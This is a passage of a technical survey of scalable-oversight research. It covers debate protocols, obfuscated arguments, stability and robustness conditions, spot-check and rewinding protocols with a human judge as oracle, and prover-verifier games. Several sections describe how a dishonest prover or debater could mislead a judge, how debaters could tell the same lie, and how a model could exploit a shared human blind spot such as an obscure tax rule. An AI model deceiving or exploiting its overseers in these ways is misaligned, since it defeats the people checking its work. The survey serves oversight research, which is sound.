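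The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to write out her argument in full. A programmer defending a piece of software this way would have to document why each part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The theorem therefore applies only to arguments that people could have checked themselves, given enough time, whereas the 2018 debates were meant to handle exponentially longer ones. The theorem also assumes that honest debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and the paper leaves open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions.

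### When people disagree

Real people don't all give the same answer to a question, so the paper also includes a theorem for an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to collect studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest. When Alice reaches a study, she states the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

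If Bob doesn't dispute the number, the plan must still keep or discard the study. Alice can't choose, because she would pick whichever outcome suited her. Instead, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers, subtract 1 if the total exceeds 1, and discard the study if the result is at most 3/4. The result is random as long as one of them is honest.

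This protocol needs an extra condition, because Alice can misstate many probabilities by amounts too small for anyone to detect. Suppose a plan accepts a proposal only if 1,000 separate judgements are all "yes", and each is "yes" with probability 99.8%. The plan then accepts about 14% of the time. If Alice reports 99.99% for each judgement, the plan accepts about 90% of the time.

The condition, called *K*-Lipschitz, requires the probability of the final answer to change by less than *K*δ if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ. In the example, *K* is at least 400. If the plan instead followed the majority of 1,000 judgements, each with a 90% chance of "yes", *K* would be less than 3.

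The judge's number of questions grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. If *K* is constant, so is the number of questions, but it can still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but this one is far from practical. The right side is guaranteed to win with probability at least 3/5, which the judge can raise by repeating the debate. The authors also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

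### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that split a claim into parts and examine only one of them. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, whereas before he had to find the false part.

1. Answer: Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A computer draws an answer with that probability, and Alice wins a small prize if it matches hers.
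2. Split: Alice divides the claim into parts. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true from which parts are true.
3. Call: Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
4. Estimate: Bob gives a probability for each part, which may depend on whether other parts are true.
5. Compare: if Bob's new estimates imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains the difference if she called its direction correctly and loses it if she called the opposite one.
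6. Recurse: Alice picks the part where she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest off, and that part becomes the new claim.

When the debate reaches its last claim, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and a person decides whether the claim is true. Alice gains or loses the gap between Bob's estimate and the truth, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The prizes grow each round.

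To see how this affects an obfuscated argument, suppose there is only one split, and the opening answer, the comparison and the final judgement have weights of 1, 2 and 4. Both debaters can tell that a proposed dam would fail, but Alice argues that it would hold. Her argument depends on ten claims all being true. One is false, and neither debater knows which.

If Bob had to name the false claim, he would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that the dam has a 0% chance of holding, that each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high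 reverses the gains and losses, which again average 0. If she had admitted that the dam would fail, her answer would have matched Bob's and earned her 1.

If Alice knew which claim was false, she could pick it, say that 90% is too high, and gain 3.6. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the protocol on the Alignment Forum, where a commenter asked what happens when only Alice knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have access to the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. It doesn't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

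### Stability

Bob can use the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose the dam would hold, all ten claims are true, and Alice says so. Bob again gives 0% for the dam, which is completely wrong, and 90% for each claim, which is only 10 percentage points too low. Alice picks any claim, says that 90% is too low, and gains 0.4. She would have gained 1 if Bob had been honest, so he does better by lying.

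Now suppose Alice has ten pieces of evidence and the dam counts as safe if at least six of them are true. To maintain that the dam has no chance of being safe, Bob has to say that at least five pieces are always false. His estimates then average at most 50%, so Alice can pick a piece on which he is at least 50 percentage points off.

| Truth | Alice's answer | Bob's estimate for the dam | Alice's average gain |
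|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten necessary claims is false | "It will hold" | 0% | 0 |
| One of ten necessary claims is false | "It will fail" | 0% | 1 |
| All ten necessary claims are true | "It will hold" | 100% | 1 |
| All ten necessary claims are true | "It will hold" | 0% | 0.4 |
| All ten pieces are true, six would be enough | "It will hold" | 0% | At least 2 |

Stability is the property that separates the last two rows. Let *zᵢ* be 1 if part *i* is true and 0 if it is false, and let *pᵢ* be Bob's estimate for it. Let *z* be the truth of the whole claim in the same way, and *P* the probability that Bob's estimates imply for it. A way of splitting the claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however Bob's errors are correlated,

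|*pᵢ* − *zᵢ*| ≤ ε for every part *i* implies |*P* − *z*| ≤ ρε.

This means that when the errors about the parts are small, the error about the whole is at most ρ times as large. The argument with ten necessary claims has ρ = 10, and the one that needs six out of ten has ρ = 2. Scientists make a similar check when they combine many studies and test whether the conclusion still holds when each study is left out in turn.

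Prizes have to grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that what Alice gains when she catches Bob outweighs everything she lost earlier. The example used a factor of 2, which was enough for the last row but not for the one above it. A factor of 10 would protect the fragile argument too, but it would make the opening prize much smaller relative to the later ones. After five splits, the opening prize is 1/64 of the largest prize with ρ = 2 and one millionth with ρ = 10. Alice loses the opening prize if she lies, so with ρ = 10 training would need a huge number of debates to show that honesty is the better strategy.

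The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average gain of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) of the largest prize over *d* splits, no matter how powerful Bob is, if every split is ρ-stable and she can answer every part correctly. It also shows that for any strategy Alice might follow, a Bob of limited size can hold her average gain to roughly the same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the 2025 version of this theorem.

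Only the first half needs stability. An honest Alice may lose if her argument is fragile, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making hers fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

They also show how to make arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used a similar method to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But if ten surveys of the dam's foundations used the same faulty instrument, a majority vote would be stable and wrong. The protocol cannot check for this, so voting depends on the independence assumption for safety as well as stability.

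### A proof that Bob exists

Bob's estimates for the dam were easy to choose. In general, he needs estimates that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. On average over many questions, no test she could run would distinguish the true answers from answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Alice then can't reliably predict whether his estimates are too high or too low.

The proof constructs these estimates by repeated correction. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to reduce the difference, then looks for another test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. Each adjustment makes Bob only slightly larger, so he doesn't become exponentially larger than Alice as the questions get longer.

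But Bob's size grows exponentially with the number of parts. With *q* parts there are 2ᵠ combinations of answers, and the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of at least 2²ᵠ. That is about a thousand for five parts, a million for ten and a trillion for twenty. The theorem therefore requires the number of parts in each split to stay fixed as the questions get longer.

A bigger obstacle is that each adjustment requires the true answers, which in general take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this algorithm. Its purpose is to prove that a suitable Bob of modest size exists. As with the 2018 theorem, developers would still have to find him through training.

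The order of play also matters. The proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then constructs a Bob to answer it, which is known as a Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper suggests training in the same order, with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, so Alice should learn to answer almost all questions correctly, but the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

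### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who led the 2020 experiments, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading. In the discussion below the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes described two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. Or someone might design a protocol that can distinguish an obfuscated argument from a long honest one in which the debaters could find any flaw.

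Prover-estimator debate leaves open whether honest debaters can usually find stable arguments. Barnes thought it was easy to think of cases where they can't, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without being shown any translations. Such cases may be rare, and Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

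Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. Pfau suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscated arguments had to be a problem only for completeness, the requirement that true claims can win, or might consider a proof that small Bobs exist too weak to matter in practice. Pfau thought most people who knew about the problem didn't know it was limited to completeness, and should change their views significantly. Barnes replied that obfuscated arguments had always been a completeness problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from the 2020 post.

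Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. In a separate reply, he said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know the answers to its parts. Without the last condition, he said, one could rewrite almost any problem in algebraic form and get as much independent evidence as one liked.

Barnes's account of what the theorem covers is more accurate. In the example of a safe dam with ten necessary claims, Alice is right and knows that every claim is true, but she still loses. The same happens with a mathematical proof in which every step matters. But the theorem improves on rejecting every suspicious argument, because it allows stable ones even if they are too long to check in full. Pfau expected language models to carry over much of their ability from checkable tasks to less checkable questions anyway. He thought the practical value of debate depends on how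 many resources it takes to make that transfer more reliable.

Another commenter asked what happens if people share a bias, such as always finding cheerful claims more probable. Alice could word her claims so that human judgements about them contradict each other, which would force Bob to contradict either the judge or himself. Irving answered that debate is a faster way to carry out a large evaluation that people could in principle do in full. Biased judgements that would ruin the full evaluation can therefore ruin debate too.

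### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems without asking Bob for estimates. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and marks 66 as supporting it. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her marks are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of choosing a wrong one, even if he can't evaluate any of the papers.

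If Alice marks only 50 papers as supporting her claim, one mistake overturns it, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding that mistake. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses immediately. The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. It is just under 4 for Alice's 66 marks and 50 for her 50 marks. Bob can use the rule and Alice's marks to calculate both this value and the best probabilities for his random choice.

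If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ after *d* rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ claims, almost a million.

This removes the main weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Bob's strategy no longer depends on an algorithm that nobody can run. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice still has to know whether her claims are true, and her argument still has to be stable.

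Li and colleagues also prove that the stability requirement can't be avoided within this framework. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, Bob and the judge together need a number of queries to human judgement proportional to ρᵈ. This holds for every protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box. If a claim depends on all its parts being true, ρ is the number of parts, and debate saves no queries compared with checking everything. The result supports Barnes's view that long, fragile arguments remain a problem. Getting around it would require a different assumption about human judgement, or perhaps a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Chen and colleagues use a condition similar to stability to do without the second debater.

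### How little of a debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the question and the debate combined, to reach the right verdict under optimal play. Their main theorem is that this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus advice, a hint of polynomial length that can depend on the question's length but not its content.

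Log *n* bits are enough because Alice can write out the judge's calculation and Bob can point to one step. No other problems qualify because a judge who reads *a* log₂ *n* bits can see at most *nᵃ* different sequences of bits, so a table of polynomial size can list what the judge does in each case, and the advice can contain that table.

A judge who reads much less than this can't always decide correctly. Where the judge looks next depends only on the bits read so far, so a judge who reads *k* bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places to look across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, those places must include all million bits, so the judge has to read about 20 bits. Letting the judge toss coins reduces that number by at most about three.

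It would be very hard to prove that some problem in NP needs as many as log₂ *n* + 6 bits, because the proof would imply that any circuit for that problem has at least 8*n* logic gates. The best lower bound the paper cites for such a problem is about 5*n*.

But this theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge reads so little because Bob has already found the wrong step, which a debater with limited computing power couldn't do in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters were limited, or if the debate depended on questions about human values. The number of bits the judge reads also doesn't measure how long each one takes to judge. In the proof, the judge checks a single logic gate, whereas a lawyer might need an afternoon to decide whether two clauses conflict.

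### Have experiments tested these protocols?

Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate included no planted flaws, so it couldn't show whether Bob's estimates protect against obfuscation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites experiments in which debaters quote passages from an article to a judge who hasn't read it. Those debates have two opposed sides and a limited judge, but the debaters don't write out a full calculation for the judge to spot-check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theorem predicts.

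Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to see training experiments based on prover-estimator debate, though Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect that its exact rules are too restrictive to train with. They recommend keeping the main features: Alice chooses what to examine, Bob expresses his uncertainty as probabilities, and Alice earns rewards for predicting the direction of his errors.

Pfau proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a proof from a textbook and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, before a judge who can't see the proof. Because other correct proofs may exist, a dishonest debater could present one of those instead. The honest debater would then have to argue that the textbook's approach is more natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

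## Whether one prover can replace two when the judge is a human

Shamir's theorem shows that a verifier who tosses coins can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, yet the 2018 debate theorem uses two debaters to reach the same class. The second debater adds overhead and helps only if training sets it against the first. Alignment researchers still wanted a second debater because Shamir's proof has a step that nobody can carry out when the judge is a person.

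### Turning logic into arithmetic

Suppose a company wants to know whether a contract stays valid no matter which of two optional clauses, 9 and 14, the parties strike out. Let *x* be 1 if clause 9 stays and 0 if it goes, and let *y* do the same for clause 14. For now, assume the contract is valid exactly when at least one of them stays. The claim that the contract is always valid is then ∀*x* ∀*y* (*x* or *y*), which is false because the parties could strike out both clauses.

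The proof of IP = PSPACE translates formulas like this one into polynomials:

| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not *x* | 1 − *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *xy* |
| *x* or *y* | 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which equals *x* + *y* − *xy* |
| for all *y* | Multiply the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 |
| there exists *y* | Combine the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 with the rule for "or" |

The polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. It also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, so the verifier can test the prover at points that have no meaning in the original formula. The prover and verifier calculate in a finite field, which here means they keep only the remainder after dividing by the prime 101.

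Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the formula about the contract equals 1.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in *x* that remains after dealing with "for all *y*". The true one is *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 multiply to 0, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends the constant polynomial 1 instead.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 37, and sets *x* to it. According to the prover's polynomial the result should be 1, but the true value is 37.
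3. The verifier asks for the polynomial in *y* with *x* fixed at 37. The true one is 37 − 36*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 37. The prover needs them to multiply to 1, so it lies again and sends the constant 1.
4. The verifier picks *y* = 5 and works out *x* + *y* − *xy* without help. The answer is −143, which is 59 in this field. The prover's polynomial gives 1, so the verifier rejects the claim.

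A prover who lies once must keep lying until the verifier reaches a value they can calculate, which exposes the lie. The prover avoids detection only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The verifier here accepts a polynomial of degree at most 2 in step 1 and at most 1 in step 3, so a lie goes undetected with probability at most 3/101, and a larger prime makes that probability negligible.

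With 100 optional clauses there would be about 10³⁰ versions of the contract, but the conversation would still be short, and the verifier would still evaluate the formula only once, at the end. (The full proof has extra steps that keep the degrees low.)

### Where a human judge breaks the proof

Now suppose no simple rule decides validity, so the company has to ask a lawyer. The lawyer can read the contract with both clauses, either one, or neither. But in step 4 the verifier needs the lawyer's opinion of the contract in which *x* is 37 and *y* is 5, and no such contract exists.

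With two clauses, the verifier could calculate that value from the lawyer's opinions of all four versions. With 100 clauses, the value would depend on about 10³⁰ opinions. A prover with unlimited computing power could still calculate it, but the verifier couldn't check the result. Asking the lawyer to make up answers wouldn't help, because the answers would almost certainly not fit a single low-degree polynomial.

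A cleverer proof can't fix this in general. Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles. With almost any oracle, there are even purely "for all" claims, like the one about the contract, that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier.

Debate avoids the problem because the debaters choose only ordinary values. For example, Bob says that the parties might strike out both clauses, and the lawyer reads only that version. This argument holds whatever is inside the black box, so the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises.

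The paper's title refers to an old conjecture that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds for ordinary computation. Shamir's theorem and the result by Chang and colleagues together refute it. Oracle results are therefore an unreliable guide to ordinary computation. They are still relevant to alignment, because there the oracle stands for a judge who is actually present.

### Irving's heuristic

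In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, writing with Simon Marshall for UK AISI, turned this into the heuristic that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Irving also listed what each complexity class requires with and without this condition. Chen and colleagues take the heuristic as their starting point.

| Class | If the result needn't relativise | If it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
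| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine saved copies of each other |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers to a memory of any size |

RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm, however long it takes. Irving calls the last row silly because no real computer has unlimited memory.

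The provers in the middle column may be malicious, and those in the NEXP row may have agreed on their lies beforehand. The theorems in the right-hand column assume that the provers compete and play optimally, which Irving acknowledges is a much stronger assumption.

He also sets limits on the heuristic. It has no exact definition of a result that fails to relativise. Someone may find a useful exception, which would be welcome because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger. The heuristic applies only when the verifier is something messy like a person, not when a program can do the checking, and it gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. A single oracle that everyone can query represents human intuition, but not what a model knows and people don't. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents that extra knowledge with a second oracle, which can answer some questions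 to which the human oracle can only reply "I don't know".

### The case against a second debater

Chen and colleagues object to debate's assumptions that both models have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Guan and colleagues add that a truthful debater amounts to a powerful AI system on the judge's side, but oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any of their systems.

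The point about equal abilities doesn't apply to the form of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play, under which the debater who is right always wins, so it doesn't need to assume that debaters are truthful. But relying on the theorem means assuming that training produces optimal play. If training instead produces two debaters who tell the same lie, or a Bob who never objects, the judge has no protection, whereas a sound interactive proof protects the verifier from every possible prover.

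For some computations that involve an oracle, a single prover can't offer this protection unless the verifier makes many oracle queries. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied the random oracle model (ROM), in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. They proved that for some computations of *t* steps, the number of queries the verifier makes must grow in proportion to *t*, so the prover can reduce it by at most a constant factor. The result holds even if the prover and verifier can communicate at length and the verifier can run for far longer than the computation took. It also holds if the protocol only has to withstand cheaters with limited resources, as is usual in cryptography.

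Suppose a contract is sound only if a lawyer would answer "yes" to all 1,000 questions about it, and the answer to one of them is "no". A cheating prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if that answer were "yes", so the verifier can detect the lie only by asking the lawyer that question. If nothing reveals which question it is, a verifier who asks 100 of them will catch the lie at most one time in ten. In a debate, the verifier needs to ask only one question, because Bob says which one.

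### Robust computations and spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid this theorem by excluding computations that depend on every answer. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the contract passes if more than half of the 1,000 answers are "yes", and 600 of them are. Changing any 99 answers leaves at least 501 "yes" answers, so the verdict is robust with ε = 9.9%. If the contract passes only when all 1,000 answers are "yes", changing one answer can reverse the verdict.

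Their simplest protocol for robust computations has four steps.

1. Record: the prover carries out the whole computation, predicting what a person would say each time it needs human judgement, and lists the questions and answers.
2. Commit: the prover sends the verifier a hash of the list, which is a short fingerprint that stops the prover from altering the list later.
3. Prove: the prover shows, with a standard cryptographic proof, that these answers lead to the claimed output.
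4. Check: the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, the prover reveals them, and a person answers those questions.

The person matters only in step 4. Step 3 is possible because the recorded answers take the person's place. This leaves an ordinary computation with no black box, so methods that don't relativise work again.

If the claimed output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. With ε = 10%, twenty random checks miss every wrong answer about 12% of the time, and 44 checks do so less than 1% of the time. These figures are the same whether the list has a thousand answers or a billion.

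This version is secure only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could forge the hash. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against unlimited provers, but it needs more human time when questions depend on earlier answers. If the questions come in *d* layers, each depending on the layers before, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to *d*/ε.

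Robustness resembles the stability that prover-estimator debate requires, and it rules out many of the same arguments. But fragility is more dangerous here, because a prover can lie about a fragile computation by changing one answer out of a million, and will probably not be caught. So the verifier has to know that the computation is robust before trusting the result. Chen and colleagues suggest building robustness in, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks would qualify.

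Another protocol handles fragile computations. Its verifier needs only one query, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial that answers questions at any point of the field. Such an oracle could answer at *x* = 37, where the lawyer couldn't judge a contract. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but calculating the polynomial's value at a random point generally means reading the whole database, so the verifier would need a trusted party to calculate it. Nobody knows of such an extension for human judgement.

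Both protocols assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people don't know how to do the task at all.

### Rewinding

Guan and colleagues replace the hash with rewinding, which is possible because developers control the machine that runs the model.

Without commitment, a prover could invent each entry when the verifier asks for it and fit it to the entries it has already revealed. With rewinding, the verifier saves the model's state once the model has settled its list, and restores that state before every question. The model then gives the same reply about entry 12 whether or not the verifier has already asked about entry 11, provided the saved state includes any random numbers the model uses. Its possible replies therefore form a fixed list, even if the model never wrote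 one out.

The rest of the proof needs only a fixed list, so this method works against provers with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of layers of questions. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier spends time roughly proportional to 1/ε plus the length of the input and output.

Guan and colleagues prove that a prover the verifier can rewind has the same power as several provers who can't communicate. In effect, the second prover is a saved copy of the first. The copies don't have to compete as debaters do, because robustness and random checks replace Bob's search for the error.

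Rewinding also removes the need for unproven cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues consider these assumptions less safe than they used to be, citing the AI-discovered results of October 2026 against the exponential-time hypothesis and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those results. In a separate test on an ordinary computation with no oracle, a rewound prover ran about twice as fast as one that used cryptographic commitments.

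### A test with 67 million questions

For their main experiment, Guan and colleagues rebuilt the six-pixel judge network from the 2018 MNIST debates to serve as the oracle. The computation queried it on many random six-pixel views of one image, checking each view for a particular digit, and accepted the digit if more than half of the answers were "yes". The researchers varied the number of views from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ and ran the protocol on 50 images at each size, or slightly fewer at the largest sizes.

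| Views | Verifier's queries to the judge | Verifier's time, compared with doing the whole computation | Prover's time, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long | 117 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.2 times as long | 61 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long | 59 times |

The verifier made a median of about 76 queries at every size, compared with 67 million for the largest computation, and this kept the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. The number of queries hardly changed with size because robustness stayed about the same. A median of roughly 31% of the answers could change without reversing the verdict.

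The timings understate the savings in one respect. The researchers had computed the judge's answers in advance, so each query was only a table look-up. If every query meant running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would start to save time at a much smaller size.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the protocol is useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate this majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as the protocol checks. A prover becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and this computation did neither. The researchers also selected images for which the verdict was robust. They could measure robustness exactly because they had all the judge's answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring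 the prover, although restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe another way to use only one prover. They mainly study whether a verifier can check a claim about confidential data, such as the structure of a new drug, without learning anything else about it. They prove that this is impossible in general when the check involves an oracle, even with debate. It becomes possible if the oracle cryptographically signs each answer, and the verifier then also does little work, even if the computation is fragile.

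The signatures are less useful for human judgement, though, because they save the verifier's time but not the time of the people who supply the judgement. The prover can't sign its own predictions of what a person would say, so a person has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer.

### When people make the same mistake

Spot checks compare the prover's list with a person's answers. If the person gives a wrong answer and the prover predicted that same answer, the check passes. The protocols therefore guarantee only that the output matches what the computation would produce with real human answers.

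Robustness also gives some protection against human error. If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions a robust computation actually uses, correcting those answers wouldn't change the output. This holds whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern, because the definition of robustness covers every possible set of changes up to that size.

Asking more people lowers the share only if they make different mistakes, just as extra surveys of the dam helped only if they didn't all use the same faulty instrument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors that many evaluators share.

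The UK AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why a low error rate on everyday questions is not enough. Suppose lawyers misjudge 1% of the clauses they normally see, nearly all of them about one obscure tax rule. A model that drafts contracts could learn to put that rule in every contract, so that the lawyers would misjudge most of the questions they were asked. The post describes this as a danger in debate, but a single prover that writes the contract could do the same. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval has this effect even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

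The post's partial remedy brings Bob back. Before the debate, he fixes a rule that marks some questions as ones humans can't be trusted to answer. When the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the answer with any other. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from an agreed distribution. With unlimited debaters, Alice then wins only if her argument survives every set of errors of that size. The rule would be far too long to write down, so a saved copy of Bob applies it, and the judge restores that copy before each question.

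A commenter pointed out that this may give Bob too much power. Any one topic makes up a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so he could mark everything relevant to the debate, and Alice would lose even when she was right. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. A respondent replied that larger teams of experts with more time could provide better answers to some questions for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how much protection the system can have while still making progress, not by how often people are wrong.

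## Prover-verifier games and models trained to prove their answers

A theorist who designs an interactive proof decides in advance what the verifier will ask and which replies it will accept. Nobody knows how to write such rules for most tasks language models do. In a prover-verifier game, two models, a prover and a verifier, learn the rules by playing against each other. Researchers hope the verifier learns to require evidence that the prover can give only for true claims.

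*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier one message. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Both models therefore gain from real evidence when the right answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover tries to mislead the verifier, which gets practice at resisting it. The game resembles NP because the prover sends only one message.

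### Why the verifier has to commit first

The players can choose their strategies in different orders, and the question can come before, between or after their choices. Anil and colleagues worked out what happens at equilibrium in all eight cases.

| Order | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, question comes later (two cases) | Always complete and sound |
| Both commit at once, then the question comes | Can be complete and sound, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
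| Prover commits, then verifier, then the question comes | Prover reveals nothing |
| Question comes before the verifier commits (four cases) | Verifier adopts a fixed answer and ignores the prover |

The third row follows from the prover's penalty, which is −ln *p* when the verifier assigns "yes" a probability of *p*. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" half the time. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier assigns "yes" 50% every time, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% to true claims and 10% to false ones, the penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. When the prover commits to a strategy first and the verifier then adapts to it, the prover therefore minimizes its average penalty by sending noise.

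A verifier that commits first can adopt a rule such as "accept only if the prover points to a blue plus sign". The prover can't change the rule, so its best response is to supply real evidence whenever there is some. The theorem assumes that the verifier could learn a complete and sound rule, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

Anil and colleagues tried the game on 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but it could look at only part of the image, while the prover saw all of it. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus. If there was no blue plus, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

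The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and no false ones. When they optimised the messages directly, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for resisting false claims. A verifier trained with a prover that always helped scored 0, because it had learned to accept whatever the prover claimed. So the resistance came from training against an adversary, at least in a task where a good rule is easy to state. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some false proofs.

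### Readable solutions to school mathematics

OpenAI ran the first large test with language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first describe a side effect of ordinary training. A model rewarded only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems solved more of them, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones.

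The prover in their game was a model from the GPT-4 family that played two roles, depending on its prompt. The main verifier was a smaller model that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds.
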